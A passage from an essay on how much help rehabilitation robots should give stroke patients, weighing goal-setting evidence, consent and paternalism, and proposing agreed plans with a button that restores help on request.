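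Many patients already help decide what ability to aim for through goal setting, agreeing with their clinicians on a target such as walking 20 metres or going to a concert. Stroke guidelines recommend goal setting, but Ris, Marwaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Patient-centered goal-setting in stroke rehabilitation* that in practice it happens only partly or not at all.

Fišerová, Duchoňová and colleagues (2026), in *Goal setting in stroke rehabilitation*, examined eight studies with 108 clinicians. Some patients arrive with clear goals, but often the clinician takes the lead. Some patients hand over the decision, saying things like "you are the expert", and others don't yet understand what rehabilitation involves. Clinicians described disagreements with families and among themselves, and said that busy wards left little time to find out what a patient cared about. A goal on a patient's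 chart may therefore come mostly from the clinician.

The evidence that goal setting improves recovery is limited. *Building and Sustaining Inpatient-Clinician Collaboration in Spinal Cord Injury Rehabilitation* summarises a Cochrane review that found only low-quality evidence, which favoured quality of life, emotional state and confidence over physical outcomes. The review called for research on how difficult goals should be. An earlier review, however, found strong evidence that specific, challenging goals set by clinicians can improve performance in some clinical contexts.

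*Efficacy of goal-directed rehabilitation on functional recovery in patients with cerebral infarction* (2026) reports that patients whose therapy was organised around individual goals gained 7 points more on the Barthel index, a score of everyday activities, and 5 more on the Fugl-Meyer scale than patients with conventional therapy. But the researchers compared existing records and did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

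Having a goal is not the same as consenting to less help. Someone who wants to cook again may not have considered that the robot will let their arm tire in pursuit of that goal. The contract that participants in the mitt trial signed came closer to consent, because they knew what they would give up, for how long and why.

A patient and therapist could make a specific agreement about how much a robot helps. Suppose the robot carries half the weight of the patient's arm. They might agree to cut this by five percentage points a week, as long as the patient completes eight lifts out of ten, and to test the arm without the robot after a month. They would also agree on what suspends the plan, such as pain or a poor night's sleep. The robot would then follow the agreed rule, and the patient could reconsider it at the one-month test.

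### The case for withholding help

Suppose this patient asks for more help halfway through a session. The argument for a robot that does not give it has four premises:

1. The patient wants to move the arm alone later more than they want an easier session now.
2. With less help, the patient will make more effort.
3. More effort now will lead to better movement without the robot later.
4. The patient agreed to reduced help, knowing what the sessions would be like.

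Only the patient can say whether they value later movement more, and Fišerová and colleagues' findings suggest that clinicians often don't have time to ask. There is good experimental evidence that patients make more effort when they get less help, although a discouraged patient may give up.

The link from effort to recovery is the weakest part of the case for limiting help. Reinkensmeyer writes that robots must prevent slacking because recovery through use requires effort. He knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative, and one of them used an early Lokomat that did not address slacking. But the trials that varied the help while keeping the practice similar do not show that less help is better on average.

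This uncertainty also affects consent. A patient told only that hard work will restore the arm has not knowingly agreed to certain effort for a possible gain. Patients should also know the alternatives. Hasson and colleagues cite a 2020 clinical guideline that advised against the robotic treadmill training then available for stroke, spinal cord injury and brain injury. The 2026 reviews of goal setting do not settle how much help a robot should give once patient and clinician have agreed on a goal.

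### Objections and replies

Refusing an adult the help they ask for, for their own good, is paternalism. A plan the patient agreed to can justify starting with little help, because following it can be defended as carrying out the patient's own decision. It does not justify refusing to change the level during the session, when the patient knows things they did not know when they made the plan, such as how much the shoulder hurts today.

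A button that restores the help immediately would respect both decisions. People usually slack without deciding to, so requiring a button press for more help would prevent it from increasing unnoticed while keeping it available to patients who want it. The therapist and patient could later look at how often the patient pressed the button and adjust the plan.

Critics can also point out that robots often misjudge the people they help. Li and colleagues' estimator would probably miss fatigue that begins in the nervous system, and Kalinowska and colleagues' filter barely detects differences in skill. Therapists disagree about the right amount of help too. Too much help is also an error, but a patient who gets too much loses some practice, while one who gets too little may fail repeatedly, hurt themselves or stop coming.

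Some ways of reducing help don't require finding out why a patient is struggling. Pneu-WREX increases its force again when the hand sags, which protects patients whose movement gets worse. It doesn't protect patients who stay on target by using nearly all their strength, so the robot or therapist would still have to ask them how they feel.

The case for withholding help depends on effort improving later movement, which it does not do for people whose function will not return. Making a meal harder to eat does not improve the hands of someone whose hands are permanently paralysed. Clinicians may not be sure who will recover, since some people improve years after a stroke. This uncertainty is a reason to offer a trial period of reduced help, with unassisted tests before and after, and to restore the help if nothing has changed. For someone with a progressive disease, an unchanged score may be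 a success, so the therapist would have to compare it with the decline they expected.

Even a patient who would recover may have better uses for the effort. Someone who spends an hour struggling to get dressed may have no energy left for work or their children, and disabled people are as entitled as anyone else to decide what to spend their strength on. Wilson's account of autonomy supports this, because it includes acting on one's own values as well as doing things unaided. One reply is that robots should withhold help only in therapy sessions, and not when fetching a mug at home.

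Hidaka and colleagues' records suggest that everyday use may be the practice that matters, which is a difficulty for this reply. A person who wants the benefit of that practice could ask the home robot to put the mug on their weaker side for two weeks. The robot should then return to the old arrangement unless the person renews the request.
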